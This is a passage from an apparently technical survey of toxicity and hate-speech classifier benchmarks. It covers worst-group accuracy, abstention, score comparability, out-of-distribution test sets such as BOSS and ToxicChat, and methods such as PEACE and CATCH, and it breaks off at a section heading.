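Flagging more comments improves worst-group accuracy only up to a point. The last classifier in the table catches the largest share of toxic comments but has the lowest worst-group accuracy. Its worst group is probably non-toxic comments about Black or White people, which had the highest false positive rates in WILDS. A developer can't see this problem without identity labels in the validation set.

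For every 1,000 comments in this test set, the better group DRO classifier catches about 13 more toxic comments than the standard one and flags 36 more harmless ones. The tradeoff would be worse on a site with less toxicity. If 8% of comments were toxic, the same rates would mean catching 6 more toxic comments per 1,000 and flagging 41 more harmless ones.

Calibration error measures how far, on average, a classifier's confidence is from its actual accuracy. It rises because class balancing inflates the toxicity scores. A site can correct the error by recalibrating the scores on comments with the natural mix of classes and then lowering the threshold. This doesn't restore the lost precision, because the same harmless comments still get flagged.

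Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower precision and worse calibration on several datasets, which they call an intrinsic tradeoff. Methods differ, however, in how much precision they lose for a given gain in worst-group accuracy. With identity labels available, group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 70.6% and a precision of 49.6%. Balanced softmax, which corrects the loss for class frequencies, did better on both, with 71.2% and 53.5%.

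### Classifiers that abstain

A site might try to avoid these errors by letting the classifier decide only the clear cases and sending the rest to moderators. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested this on five datasets, including CivilComments. They trained BERT in the standard way and formed four groups by toxicity and by whether a comment mentions Christianity. The classifier abstained when its confidence was below a threshold, and they measured its accuracy on the remaining comments.

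As the classifier abstained more, its average accuracy rose on all five datasets. Worst-group accuracy sometimes rose a little and sometimes fell on CivilComments, and it fell steadily on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs.

Letting a classifier abstain when it is unsure can lower its accuracy on the worst group, because that group contains many confident mistakes. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 600 of 1,000 toxic comments about Christians. It then abstains on the 300 it is least sure about, of which it had labeled 200 correctly. It is right on 400 of the remaining 700, so its accuracy on the group falls from 60% to 57%.

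Jones and colleagues also compared each classifier with a reference that makes the same total numbers of correct and incorrect decisions but spreads its abstentions evenly over the groups. In the example, if abstaining removes 10% of all correct decisions and 50% of all mistakes, the reference would keep 540 correct decisions and 200 mistakes, an accuracy of 73%. The real classifiers did substantially worse than this reference on the worst group. Abstaining therefore mostly helped the groups where the classifier was already accurate.

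This kind of accuracy can fall even when less abuse gets through. In the example, the classifier misses 300 toxic comments instead of 400, and moderators see the other 100. But toxic comments that the classifier confidently passes never reach a moderator, and these mistakes are concentrated in the worst group. When Jones and colleagues used group DRO to make accuracy more equal before any abstention, abstaining improved accuracy in every group. Group DRO requires group labels for the training data.

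### Why published scores are hard to compare

SubpopBench and WILDS start from the same comments, but SubpopBench lists 148,304 training examples and WILDS lists 269,038, even though Yang and colleagues describe their data as the standard WILDS splits. The size of SubpopBench's test set seems to explain the difference. It has 71,854 examples, exactly the sum of the 16 group sizes that Koh and colleagues report. SubpopBench must therefore leave out comments that mention none of the eight identities and count each remaining comment once for every identity it mentions.

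The same procedure explains the training set's figures. Roughly 110,000 of the WILDS training comments mention an identity, so 148,304 examples would mean that each of them mentions about 1.4 identities on average. Comments that mention identities are more often toxic, so the toxic share rises from 11% to about 18%. A standard classifier trained on this data will flag more comments even without class balancing.

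Average accuracy is not comparable between the two versions, because SubpopBench leaves out many easy harmless comments. BERT's 85.4% there looks much worse than DistilBERT's 92.2% in WILDS, but a program that labels everything non-toxic would get only 82% on the SubpopBench test set. The 16 test groups themselves are the same, so worst-group scores are comparable in that respect. They still differ in the training data, the model and the way researchers choose settings, as the scores for standard training show:

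| Source | Model | Training examples | Scoring | Settings chosen by | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and colleagues | DistilBERT | 269,038 | 16 groups | Worst group | 56.0% |
| Yang and colleagues | DistilBERT | 148,304 | 16 groups | Worst group | 59.6% |
| Yang and colleagues | DistilBERT | 148,304 | 16 groups | Worse class | 51.8% |
| Yang and colleagues | BERT | 148,304 | 16 groups | Worst group | 63.2% |
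| Calculated from the previous row | BERT | 148,304 | Identities merged | Worst group | 70% |

The last two rows describe the same classifier, and merging the eight identities adds 7 points to its score. The two DistilBERT scores from SubpopBench differ by 8 points. Standard training doesn't use identity labels, so only the choice of settings and chance can explain the difference. GPT-2, an early generative language model, scored just 14.7% with standard training.

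Two worst-group scores may measure different things even when both are computed over four groups. Idrissi and colleagues divided comments by whether they mention any identity, which can hide a failure on comments about one religion. Jones and colleagues divided them by whether they mention Christianity, which ignores differences between all the other identities.

Some comparisons also combine results from several papers. For example, Park and colleagues compare SCER with scores from SubpopBench and two other papers. The SubpopBench scores they use come from the experiments in which test-set accuracy determined the settings. This gives the older methods an advantage over any method tuned only on validation data.

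### How precise the score is

The smallest of the 16 test groups contains 520 toxic comments that mention other religions, and the standard DistilBERT classifier got 57.4% of them right. The standard error of an accuracy *a* on *n* independent comments is

$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.574 \times 0.426}{520}} \approx 0.022,$$

or 2.2 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 53% to 62%. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because comments on the same article resemble one another and so are not fully independent.

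A one-point lead on this group of 520 comments amounts to about five comments. Testing both classifiers on the same comments makes the comparison more precise, but not precise enough to show that such a lead is real. If the two disagree in correctness on 52 of the comments, the standard error of the difference is about 1.4 points. SCER has a worst-group accuracy of 74.0%, which is 0.3 points higher than LISA, a method that trains on blends of pairs of examples. Park and colleagues present SCER as the best method on CivilComments, but the difference is too small to tell which of the two is better.

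Repeating the training does not solve this problem. The standard deviations that Koh and colleagues report measure variation across their five training runs. Every run uses the same 520 test comments, so if these happen to be unusually hard, all five scores will be too low.

Taking the minimum over several groups also biases the score downward. Suppose a classifier's true accuracy is 72% on all 16 groups. By chance, some groups will score above 72% and others below, and the worst-group score is the lowest of these. With the group sizes in the WILDS test set and independent errors, the average worst-group score would be about 70%. On the validation set, which is a third as large, it would be about 69%.

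The results in WILDS fit this pattern. Worst-group accuracy was 50.5% on the validation set and 56.0% on the test set with standard training, and 65.9% and 69.2% with class balancing. Average accuracy was nearly the same on both sets. However, all the methods share one validation set, so a few unusually hard comments in it could also produce this difference.

The bias is smaller when one group is clearly worse than the rest. For the class-balanced group DRO classifier in WILDS, which did worst on toxic comments about Christians, the bias is probably only a few tenths of a point. The metric therefore underestimates worst-group accuracy most when a classifier is equally accurate across groups, which is the result the benchmark is meant to reward. Researchers could estimate the bias and the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole articles from the test set and recalculating the score.

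### Label noise and unequal difficulty

A perfect classifier might still score well below 100% because some of the labels are wrong. Even a low error rate can matter in a group where few comments are toxic. Suppose annotators wrongly label 2% of harmless comments as toxic and make no other mistakes. About 250 of the 1,260 test comments that mention Christians and are labelled toxic would then be harmless, so a perfect classifier would score only 80% on this group. With the same error rate, it would score 96% on the comments about Black people that are labelled toxic, because a larger share of comments about Black people are toxic.

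This could explain part of the difference in WILDS, where class-balanced group DRO caught 69.2% of toxic comments about Christians and 79.6% of those about Black people. But a classifier's reliance on identity mentions would produce the same difference, since mentions of Christians make a comment look less toxic and mentions of Black people make it look more toxic. To separate the two explanations, researchers could ask more annotators to judge a sample of the toxic comments that classifiers miss in each group.

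Some groups can also be harder to classify than others, even with the best possible labels. Koh and colleagues therefore point out that unequal error rates needn't come from bias, and that equal ones wouldn't prove fair treatment. One way they mention to account for this in training is to compare each group's loss with an estimate of the lowest loss achievable for that group. This is difficult to estimate for small groups.

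Existing results show how much equalizing the groups could raise the worst-group score. Worst-group accuracy can't exceed balanced accuracy, because the lowest value is never higher than the average. LISA reached a worst-group accuracy of 73.7% with a balanced accuracy of 80.1%, so removing every difference between its groups would add at most about 6 points. No method in SubpopBench had a balanced accuracy above 81.3% on CivilComments. Worst-group scores much higher than 81.3% would require more consistent labels or a classifier that separates toxic from harmless comments better overall.

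### Reasons to keep the metric

Despite these limits, worst-group accuracy reveals failures that average accuracy hides. Two methods in SubpopBench, both tuned without identity labels, had similar average accuracies (80.2% and 82.7%), but their worst-group accuracies were 28.4% and 67.8%.

The metric is also useful for choosing a model. When Yang and colleagues stopped training at the highest average validation accuracy, worst-group accuracy on CivilComments was 13.7 points below the best those runs could have reached. Stopping at the highest accuracy on the worse of the two classes reduced this loss to 3.2 points without any identity labels. The 3.2-point loss is an average over many methods, and the 61.5% for group DRO shows that checking only the classes can still give a poor result.

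Worst-group accuracy treats a missed insult and a wrongly flagged comment as equally serious, which few sites would do. Publishing all 16 accuracies along with precision would let each site decide how much weight to give each kind of error. Researchers could also set every classifier's threshold to give the same precision before comparing the groups, so that a method could no longer raise its score just by flagging more comments.

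## Benchmarks that test on text from other sources

A classifier with high worst-group accuracy on CivilComments-WILDS may still fail on tweets, because that benchmark's training and test comments come from the same news sites. Other benchmarks use one large corpus for training and several corpora from different sources for testing. Researchers can then test their methods on the same shifts, which makes the methods easier to compare.

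Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, introduced BOSS, a benchmark of this kind. It covers five language tasks, each with one training corpus and three test corpora. For toxicity, classifiers train on Civil Comments, and the test corpora are:

- AdvCivil, a set of 823 altered Civil Comments. Yuan and colleagues used an automated attack that adds typos and distracting sentences to fool a classifier. Three annotators then removed comments that no longer made sense or no longer fitted their label.
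- Implicit Hate, a set of 21,480 tweets. According to *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets*, they come from the accounts of US extremist groups between 2015 and 2017. Yuan and colleagues count both explicit and implicit hate as toxic.
- ToxiGen, a set of statements about 13 minority groups written by GPT-3, an early large language model. *When to Invoke* (2026) gives its full size as about 274,000 statements. *Algorithmic Fairness in NLP* (2025) explains that its creators gave GPT-3 example statements to imitate and used a classifier during generation to make the results harder to detect. BOSS uses 940 statements for testing.

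### How Yuan and colleagues chose the corpora

The training corpus had to be large and varied, so that a model could learn the task and not just patterns specific to one source. Civil Comments was the only candidate with more than 10,000 examples of each class, and it covers six subtypes of toxicity and 24 targeted identities.

Yuan and colleagues required the test corpora to differ from the training corpus and from one another. They allowed one corpus per source and measured similarity with SimCSE, a model that turns a text into a vector. They averaged the vectors of each corpus and calculated the cosine similarity between the averages. Among the remaining candidates, they preferred those on which a trained model did worst. The table shows the accuracy of T5-large, a pretrained language model, after fine-tuning on Civil Comments.

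| Corpus | Source | Similarity to Civil Comments | Accuracy | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | News sites | 100 | 87.2% | Used for training |
| AdvCivil | Altered Civil Comments | 95 | 57.5% | Used for testing |
| Implicit Hate | Twitter | 69 | 63.8% | Used for testing |
| ToxiGen | GPT-3 | 62 | 68.8% | Used for testing |
| AbuseAnalyzer | Gab | 80 | 74.4% | Rejected as too similar |
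| Davidson | Twitter | 51 | 76.0% | Rejected in favour of Implicit Hate |
| Hate Speech | Stormfront, a white supremacist forum | 67 | 80.4% | Rejected as too easy |
| OLID | Twitter | 76 | 85.0% | Rejected as too similar |

Yuan and colleagues made exceptions to the similarity rule. They kept AdvCivil, the corpus most similar to Civil Comments, because they had deliberately built it from that dataset. For Twitter, they chose Implicit Hate over the Davidson corpus because implicit abuse is harder to detect, even though Davidson is less similar to Civil Comments.

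Similarity is also a poor predictor of classifier accuracy. Compared with Civil Comments, accuracy was 11 points lower on the Davidson corpus, which is the least similar, but 30 points lower on AdvCivil. Averaging the vectors discards most of what distinguishes one comment from another, and the measure does not use the labels.

### The case for and against choosing hard test sets

Choosing test sets on which a model does badly guarantees large drops in accuracy. On average, accuracy was 24 points lower on the three chosen corpora than on Civil Comments, but only 8 points lower on the four rejected ones. The 24-point drop is therefore a poor estimate of how much accuracy a site would lose by using a classifier trained elsewhere, and WILDS has the same limitation.

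Yuan and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that earlier benchmarks were too easy. In sentiment analysis, a model trained on Amazon reviews correctly classified 90.9% of other Amazon reviews and 92.7% of IMDb film reviews. The model would seem robust if it were tested only on IMDb, but its accuracy was just 47.4% on DynaSent, a corpus that includes sentences written to fool classifiers. They also want the benchmark to remain useful as models improve.

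This is a good reason for including hard test sets, but accuracy can also be low because a test set's labels are inconsistent or follow a rule that conflicts with the training set's. Selecting test sets with low scores therefore favours corpora with these problems. Yuan and colleagues did not fine-tune a comparison model on each test source, so BOSS provides source drops but no target drops.

The selection also depends on T5-large. Another model might perform poorly on different corpora, so comparing T5 with other models on these test sets puts T5 at a disadvantage.

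### The share of toxic text in each test set

Yuan and colleagues report accuracy but not the share of toxic text in each test set, which readers need to interpret the accuracy. We can estimate this share from the scores of two other models in the paper. A model that flags everything has an accuracy equal to the toxic share, and a model that flags nothing has an accuracy equal to the non-toxic share, so their accuracies add up to 100%. The accuracies of T0-3B without examples and LLaMA-7B with examples add up to between 100% and 104% on all four test sets, so T0-3B seems to flag almost everything and LLaMA-7B almost nothing.

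| Test set | T0-3B | LLaMA-7B | Implied toxic share | Fine-tuned T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | 10.6% | 89.7% | About 10% | 87.2% |
| AdvCivil | 80.9% | 20.2% | About 80% | 57.5% |
| Implicit Hate | 38.5% | 63.6% | About 38% | 63.8% |
| ToxiGen | 44.2% | 59.7% | About 43% | 68.8% |

The standard ToxiGen test set fits this estimate, since 406 of its 940 statements are labelled hateful, or 43%.

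Fine-tuned T5 is less accurate on Civil Comments than a program that flags nothing, probably because Yuan and colleagues balanced the classes for training. On AdvCivil, it is much less accurate than a program that flags everything. On Implicit Hate, it is only about 2 points more accurate than flagging nothing. ToxiGen is the only test set where it is clearly more accurate than both programs.

The share of toxic text in each test set also matters for how accuracy on one set relates to accuracy on another. Yuan and colleagues trained many versions of their models, varying the model size, training steps, amount of data and number of adjustable weights. They plotted each version's accuracy on Civil Comments against its accuracy on the other test sets. Versions that did better on Civil Comments also did better on Implicit Hate and ToxiGen, but the gains there were smaller. The weakest versions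 did better on these two corpora than on Civil Comments, and the strongest did worse. On AdvCivil, accuracy fell as accuracy on Civil Comments rose.

They suggest that better classifiers rely more on misleading cues, which the alterations in AdvCivil remove. But differences in how often the versions flag text would produce the same patterns. If a program flags a random share *t* of the texts in a test set with toxic share *p*, its expected accuracy is

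$$pt + (1-p)(1-t) = (1-p) - (1-2p)\,t .$$

As *t* falls from 1 to 0, accuracy rises from 10% to 90% on Civil Comments, from 38% to 62% on Implicit Hate and from 43% to 57% on ToxiGen. On AdvCivil, accuracy falls from 80% to 20%. The real plots cover similar ranges, except that accuracy on ToxiGen reaches almost 70%. Only a model that flags nearly everything can have an accuracy near 10% on Civil Comments, so flagging rates explain at least some of the pattern. Plotting AUC instead of accuracy would show how much of the pattern remains without their effect.

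### Five training methods

Yuan and colleagues then tested five methods that are meant to make models more robust:

- EDA adds copies of the training texts with some words replaced, inserted, swapped or deleted.
- FreeLB makes small changes to the word vectors during training, chosen to increase the loss.
- Focal loss gives less weight to examples that the model already classifies confidently.
- Label smoothing replaces the labels 0 and 1 with slightly less extreme values.
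- The ensemble method trains the model together with a weaker one that is supposed to absorb the misleading cues.

None of the methods improved on standard fine-tuning overall. On toxicity, FreeLB, focal loss and label smoothing scored 1 to 2 points lower than standard training on Implicit Hate and about 1 point lower on ToxiGen. The ensemble did worse on every toxicity test set, and its accuracy on AdvCivil was only 47.0%. The results for EDA are identical to those for standard training to two decimal places on all four test sets. This is probably a copying error, so these results can't be used to judge EDA.

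The one notable gain was FreeLB's accuracy of 63.6% on AdvCivil, 6 points above standard training. This may be because FreeLB flags more comments as toxic, which raises accuracy on a test set where 80% of comments are toxic. The baseline is also uncertain, because another table in the paper gives the standard model's accuracy as 50.7% instead of 57.5%. The caption describes the two results as the same, and the unexplained difference between them is larger than FreeLB's gain.

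### Fine-tuned and prompted models

Yuan and colleagues also compared fine-tuned models with two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they prompted without fine-tuning. They asked each model to choose between "benign" and "toxic" without defining either term. A second version of the prompt added labelled examples from Civil Comments.

| Model | Civil Comments | AdvCivil | Implicit Hate | ToxiGen |
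|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller T5, fine-tuned | 88.6% | 50.7% | 62.3% | 65.7% |
| T5-3B, fine-tuned | 86.3% | 60.8% | 63.1% | 70.6% |
| text-davinci-003, no examples | 74.2% | 69.1% | 60.6% | 69.0% |
| text-davinci-003, with examples | 78.2% | 66.0% | 62.0% | 77.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, no examples | 76.1% | 80.6% | 52.7% | 72.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, with examples | 60.2% | 80.6% | 54.7% | 76.1% |

They conclude that, across all five tasks, fine-tuned models do better on the source they were trained on and prompted models do better on other sources. The evidence for toxicity is mixed. The prompted models' lead on AdvCivil may come partly from flagging comments more often, which lowers accuracy on Civil Comments, where most comments are harmless. With examples in its prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo was wrong on 40% of Civil Comments. At most a quarter of these errors can be missed toxic comments, so it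 must have flagged at least a third of the harmless ones.

ToxiGen provides the fairest comparison because its classes are nearly balanced, so flagging more text barely changes accuracy. The best prompted model scored 6 points higher there than the best fine-tuned one, a gap too large to be chance with 940 statements. However, text-davinci-003 was developed from GPT-3, which wrote the statements, and this may have helped it. On Implicit Hate, both prompted models did worse than fine-tuned T5-3B. Yuan and colleagues also warn that the language models may have seen the test sets during pretraining.

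Examples from the target source were no better than examples from Civil Comments. With examples from ToxiGen's own training data, text-davinci-003 scored 75.3% and GPT-3.5 Turbo 73.9%, both about 2 points lower than with Civil Comments examples.

Implicit Hate is still difficult for newer language models. In *SMARTER*, Nghiem, Sachdeva and Daumé (2025) tested several models on sorting the corpus's tweets into explicit hate, implicit hate and neither, using prompts that defined each label. Without examples, GPT-4.1 reached a macro F1 of 0.60 and GPT-5-chat reached 0.51. With 16 examples, they reached 0.63 and 0.60. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on all the training data reached a similar 0.62. Their own method, which trains Llama on 7% of the data with generated explanations, reached 0.69.

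Even models trained on Implicit Hate make many mistakes, so a drop in performance from Civil Comments to Implicit Hate probably reflects a large difference in difficulty as well as the change in source. However, the three-way task is harder than the two-way task in BOSS, so scores on the two tasks are not directly comparable.

The choice of pretrained model can matter more than the training methods that Yuan and colleagues tested. In *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings*, Cheremetiev and colleagues fine-tuned recent text-embedding models on several implicit hate corpora. Compared with the best earlier methods, macro F1 rose by at most 1.1 points on the training corpus but by up to 20.4 points on other corpora, so testing on a single source would not have shown most of the improvement.

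### From comment sections to chatbots

People write differently to chatbots than to each other. They ask chatbots questions and give them instructions, and a toxic request can be polite. In *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied how well existing classifiers handle such text. They collected 10,166 prompts sent in March and April 2023 to a public demo of Vicuna, an open-source chatbot.

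Four of the researchers labelled the prompts, using definitions from OLID. To save work, they automatically labelled prompts as non-toxic if Perspective API scored them below about 0.04. In a trial, this rule missed only 1 of 48 toxic prompts. In the full dataset, 7.1% of the prompts are toxic. The researchers also marked jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick the chatbot into ignoring its rules, often with harmless-looking text.

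Existing tools missed most of the toxic prompts. At the recommended threshold of 0.7, Perspective had a precision of 91% but a recall of 3%. OpenAI's moderation service had a recall of 12%. The threshold was part of the problem, since Perspective's scores were informative enough to filter out harmless prompts. But Lin and colleagues found no threshold that separated toxic from harmless prompts well.

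They then fine-tuned RoBERTa on several corpora and tested every version on the prompts that people had labelled.

| Training data | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw comments | 57.1% | 19.0% | 28.4% |
| ToxiGen | 20.4% | 61.3% | 30.5% |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 36.9% | 67.5% | 47.7% |
| ConvAbuse | 59.5% | 46.7% | 51.6% |
| Six corpora combined | 50.2% | 37.2% | 42.7% |
| ToxicChat | 75.9% | 68.7% | 72.1% |

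Because the test set is the same in every row, the differences are target drops. Training on Jigsaw comments instead of ToxicChat lowered F1 by 44 points. Training on ConvAbuse, which contains abusive messages to conversational systems, produced the smallest drop, 21 points. Combining six corpora gave a lower F1 than using ConvAbuse alone, so similar data was more useful than varied data here. Adding Vicuna's reply to the input made no significant difference.

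### Recent safety classifiers on ToxicChat

Developers now train classifiers to screen messages to and from chatbots. In *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) built one, LR-Guard, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They trained separate versions on ToxicChat and on two other safety datasets, Aegis 2.0 and WildGuardMix, and tested each version on all three. The table shows F1 on unsafe prompts.

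| Trained on | Aegis 2.0 | WildGuardMix | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 88.0% | 82.9% | 70.4% |
| WildGuardMix | 82.3% | 88.9% | 69.3% |
| ToxicChat | 79.4% | 73.8% | 83.7% |

On ToxicChat, the target drop is 13 to 14 points, compared with 21 points for the best outside corpus in 2023. All three datasets contain prompts to chatbots, so the remaining loss probably comes mostly from differences in sampling and labelling. For example, a request for help with a crime can be unsafe under a broad safety policy without being toxic under OLID's definitions.

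A large model with a written policy can come closer without being deliberately trained on ToxicChat's labels. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), GPT-5 in its thinking mode reached an F1 of 81.0% with a short policy in the prompt. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard models, which OpenAI trained to apply whatever policy they are given, reached 79.3% and 79.9%. OpenAI notes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better. ToxicChat has been public since 2023, so the newer models' training data may include its prompts or labels.

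Scores from different papers are hard to compare because researchers use the dataset differently. *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (2026) uses only the 2,853 test prompts that people labelled and counts jailbreaks as harmful, which makes 12.7% of those prompts harmful. Leaving out the automatically labelled prompts can raise F1 but not lower it, because they all count as non-toxic and can add only false positives, not true positives.

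*Opir* (Stepanov and Smechov, 2026) reports macro F1 for 11 safety classifiers. The best of them, Nemotron Safety Guard v3, scored 0.85 on ToxicChat's toxicity labels. That average implies an F1 of only about 0.72 to 0.74 on toxic prompts if its F1 on harmless prompts was 0.96 to 0.98. The same classifier's macro F1 was 0.63 on a separate task that sorts ToxicChat's prompts into safe and unsafe.

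### Changing only the platform or the year

Neither BOSS nor ToxicChat isolates the effect of a new platform, because the labelling rule and the sampling also change. The same is true of many newer experiments. *Aligning Implied Statements for Implicit Hate Speech Generalizability* (2026) trains and tests across Implicit Hate, a corpus of social media posts called SBIC, and DynaHate, a set of examples that people wrote to fool a classifier. To get a common label, it counts every offensive post in SBIC as hate. A classifier can then lose accuracy between corpora just because "hate" has a broader meaning in one of them.

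Some public corpora apply one labelling scheme to posts from several platforms. HateXplain has 20,148 posts from Gab and Twitter that crowd workers labelled as hateful, offensive or normal, and SBIC includes posts from Reddit and Twitter. Researchers could use either to measure the target drop between two platforms, with training sets of equal size and equal toxic share. They would still have to check whether posts were selected in the same way on each platform.

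The study of Chinese platforms that trained its detector on COLD labelled all its test comments under one scheme, but the training data did not use that scheme. Its samples of 500 comments per platform are also too small to reveal small losses in accuracy. If exactly one of two classifiers is right on 15% of 500 comments, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is about 1.7 points, so a drop of 2 or 3 points on a target platform could easily be chance.

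*Hatevolution* covers six years on one platform but does not compare older with newer training data. The monthly samples of Italian tweets allow that comparison, but over only six months. A clean test of change over time would need several years of posts sampled in the same way, with annotators labelling posts from all the years in mixed order under one set of instructions.

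## Training methods for unseen platforms and topics

A site that adopts a toxicity classifier often has no labelled comments of its own. The site's developers can look for a classifier that works on any platform, or adapt one using the site's unlabelled comments, a small labelled sample or its written rules. Methods such as group DRO help little here because they only change how much weight each known group of comments gets in training.

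### Why reweighting is not enough

Suppose that a share $\varepsilon$ of a new platform's comments is unlike anything in the training data, and that the rest is a mixture of the old domains in proportions $q_d$. The classifier's error rate on the new platform is then

$$E_{\text{new}} = (1-\varepsilon)\sum_d q_d E_d + \varepsilon E_{\text{unfamiliar}} .$$

Group DRO trains the classifier to keep every $E_d$ low, which limits the first term whatever the proportions are. Reweighting the old comments can't limit the second term. If the classifier is wrong on 30% of comments in its worst old domain and a fifth of the new comments are unfamiliar, its error rate on the new platform could reach 44%. If the new platform also used a different labelling rule, the classifier would make additional errors on familiar comments, because reweighting doesn't change the old labels.

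Researchers designed CORAL and IRM for unseen domains, but the WILDS toxicity experiments tested them only on identity groups in comments from the same news sites. In BOSS, none of five general training methods improved on standard fine-tuning overall. Other researchers have therefore built assumptions about hate speech into the classifier or changed its training data.

### Aggression and sentiment as stable cues

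Hateful posts tend to be aggressive and negative in tone, whatever the platform. In *PEACE*, Sheth, Kumarage and colleagues (2023) use these two cues to guide a classifier. They also considered the poster's history and the surrounding conversation, but many platforms don't give access to these.

PEACE combines three RoBERTa models. Two were already trained to recognize sentiment and aggression, and PEACE does not train them further. Their attention weights roughly indicate how important each word in a post is to their output, and a small network merges the weights from both models into one weight per word. The third model learns to detect hate, and PEACE multiplies its features for each word by that word's weight. In one Reddit post, the sentiment and aggression models gave high weights to "forced eradication" and "unworthy", while two other classifiers focused on "putridity".

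It is unclear how much the weights of individual words matter. In the paper's equations, the last layer receives only the features of a single token that summarizes the post, so the cues can affect the result only through the one number that multiplies those features.

Sheth and colleagues trained PEACE and four other methods on each of five corpora and tested them on all five. The others include HateBERT, a version of BERT trained further on Reddit posts from communities suspended for promoting hate. The table shows macro F1. Where the classifier did not train on the test corpus, the score is an average over the other four training corpora.

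| Test corpus | HateBERT, trained on this corpus | HateBERT, trained on another | PEACE, trained on another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gab | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Reddit | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Wikipedia | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Twitter, Reddit and YouTube | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Facebook | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

PEACE raised the average from 0.64 to 0.70, closing about a quarter of the gap to a classifier trained on the test corpus. It was best or tied for best on 17 of the 20 pairings where the training and test corpora differed. Sheth and colleagues report average gains of 3% to 6% over the strongest alternative, depending on the training corpus.

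Some of PEACE's lead over HateBERT may come from using RoBERTa instead of BERT. But when Sheth and colleagues trained PEACE on Reddit or Gab without one or both cues, scores on other corpora fell by 5% to 13%, and RoBERTa with no cues did worst. The cues therefore seem to help, but the reason may be extra training data rather than that they are stable causes of hate. The aggression model had learned from additional labelled social media posts, and recognizing aggression is similar to recognizing hate. Training an ordinary classifier on those posts as well might bring some of the same gain.

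PEACE also did best when the target changed within the Facebook corpus. After training on comments about migrants, it scored 0.78 on comments about LGBTQ people, compared with 0.74 for HateBERT. In the other direction, it scored 0.72 and the next best method scored 0.67. PEACE made more errors on offensive comments than on calls for violence, probably because subtle hate often isn't aggressive.

### Separating hate from its target

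The same research group later developed CATCH, which learns its own cues. It splits a post's features into one part that represents the target and another that represents whether the post is hateful. Only the second part determines the label, so a change in targets should affect the predictions less.

The split is based on a causal graph. In the graph, the platform influences whom a post attacks, the target and the hateful content together produce the text, and the label depends only on the hateful content. This implies three assumptions that real data can violate:

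- The platform affects posts only through their targets. In practice, platforms also differ in slang, length and moderation.
- The label does not depend on the target. Yet "They are vermin" is hate speech if it refers to a religious group, but not under most definitions if it refers to parking inspectors.
- Every platform has the same labelling rule, which is often untrue of public corpora.

During training, CATCH has to reconstruct each post from the two parts. It also has to predict the hate label from the content part and one of eight target categories, such as race or religion, from the target part. With the published settings, the loss is

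$$L = L_{\text{hate}} + 0.5\,(L_{\text{reconstruction}} + 0.05\,L_{\text{target}} + 0.05\,L_{\text{content}}).$$

Within $L_{\text{target}}$, the penalty for predicting the wrong target has a weight of only 0.001, so its weight in the total loss is 0.000025. No term directly penalizes information about the target that remains in the content part. The separation may therefore be much weaker than in the graph.

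Sheth and colleagues tested CATCH on corpora from Gab, Reddit, Twitter and YouTube. When models were trained on one platform and tested on another, CATCH had the highest score on 11 of the 12 pairs. Its average macro F1 was 0.66, compared with 0.62 for PEACE and 0.61 for HateBERT. When models were tested on the platform they were trained on, CATCH averaged 0.81 and HateBERT 0.89, so CATCH is a poor choice for a site that has enough labels of its own.

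PEACE's lead over HateBERT was 6 points in the earlier study but only 1 point here, so such gains depend heavily on the corpora. CATCH's lead could also shrink on other corpora. The YouTube corpus has only 1,026 comments, so scores on it are imprecise.

Annotators labelled HateXplain's Gab and Twitter posts under one scheme, but HateBERT still scored only 0.63 on the tweets after training on Gab, compared with 0.86 after training on tweets. CATCH scored 0.69 on the tweets after training on Gab. However, 76% of the Gab posts are hateful, compared with 27% of the tweets, so a classifier trained on Gab probably flags too many tweets as hateful.

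CATCH needs target labels for its training posts, and many corpora lack these labels. Sheth and colleagues also tested GPT-4 with a few examples from each platform and no definition of hate. It averaged 0.65, so a prompted model already did about as well as CATCH in 2023.

### Pooling corpora

Training on many corpora exposes a classifier to more topics, targets and writing styles. Shahi and Majchrzak catalogue the definitions used in existing corpora in their review, which makes it easier to find corpora with similar labels.

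Edman and colleagues tested how pooling affects performance on an unseen corpus by retraining their 4-billion-parameter language model nine times, each time leaving out one of the nine test corpora. The table compares these versions with the original model, which they only prompted, and with the model trained on all 36 corpora. The scores are mostly macro F1.

| Training | Is the post hateful, sexist or offensive? (5 tasks) | Other tasks (12) | All tasks |
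|---|---|---|---|
| None, prompt only | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Pool without the test corpus | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Pool with the test corpus | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

On the five broad tasks, more than half of the total gain came from training on the other corpora in the pool. On the remaining tasks, which mostly involve detailed categories, most of the gain came from the test corpus's own labels. With only a prompt, GPT-5 mini averaged 0.75 on the five broad tasks, slightly more than the smaller model trained on those other corpora.

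Pooling lowered the score on six of the 17 tasks. Three of these involve deciding whether an abusive post is aimed at someone. About half of the relevant posts in one corpus have a target, compared with 85% and 88% in two others. Edman and colleagues suspect that the annotation rules or collection methods differ.

Most of the test corpora come from Twitter or Gab, and the pool contains other posts from both. The experiment therefore shows how well pooling prepares a model for new labels and topics, but not for a new platform.

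### Generated examples of implicit hate

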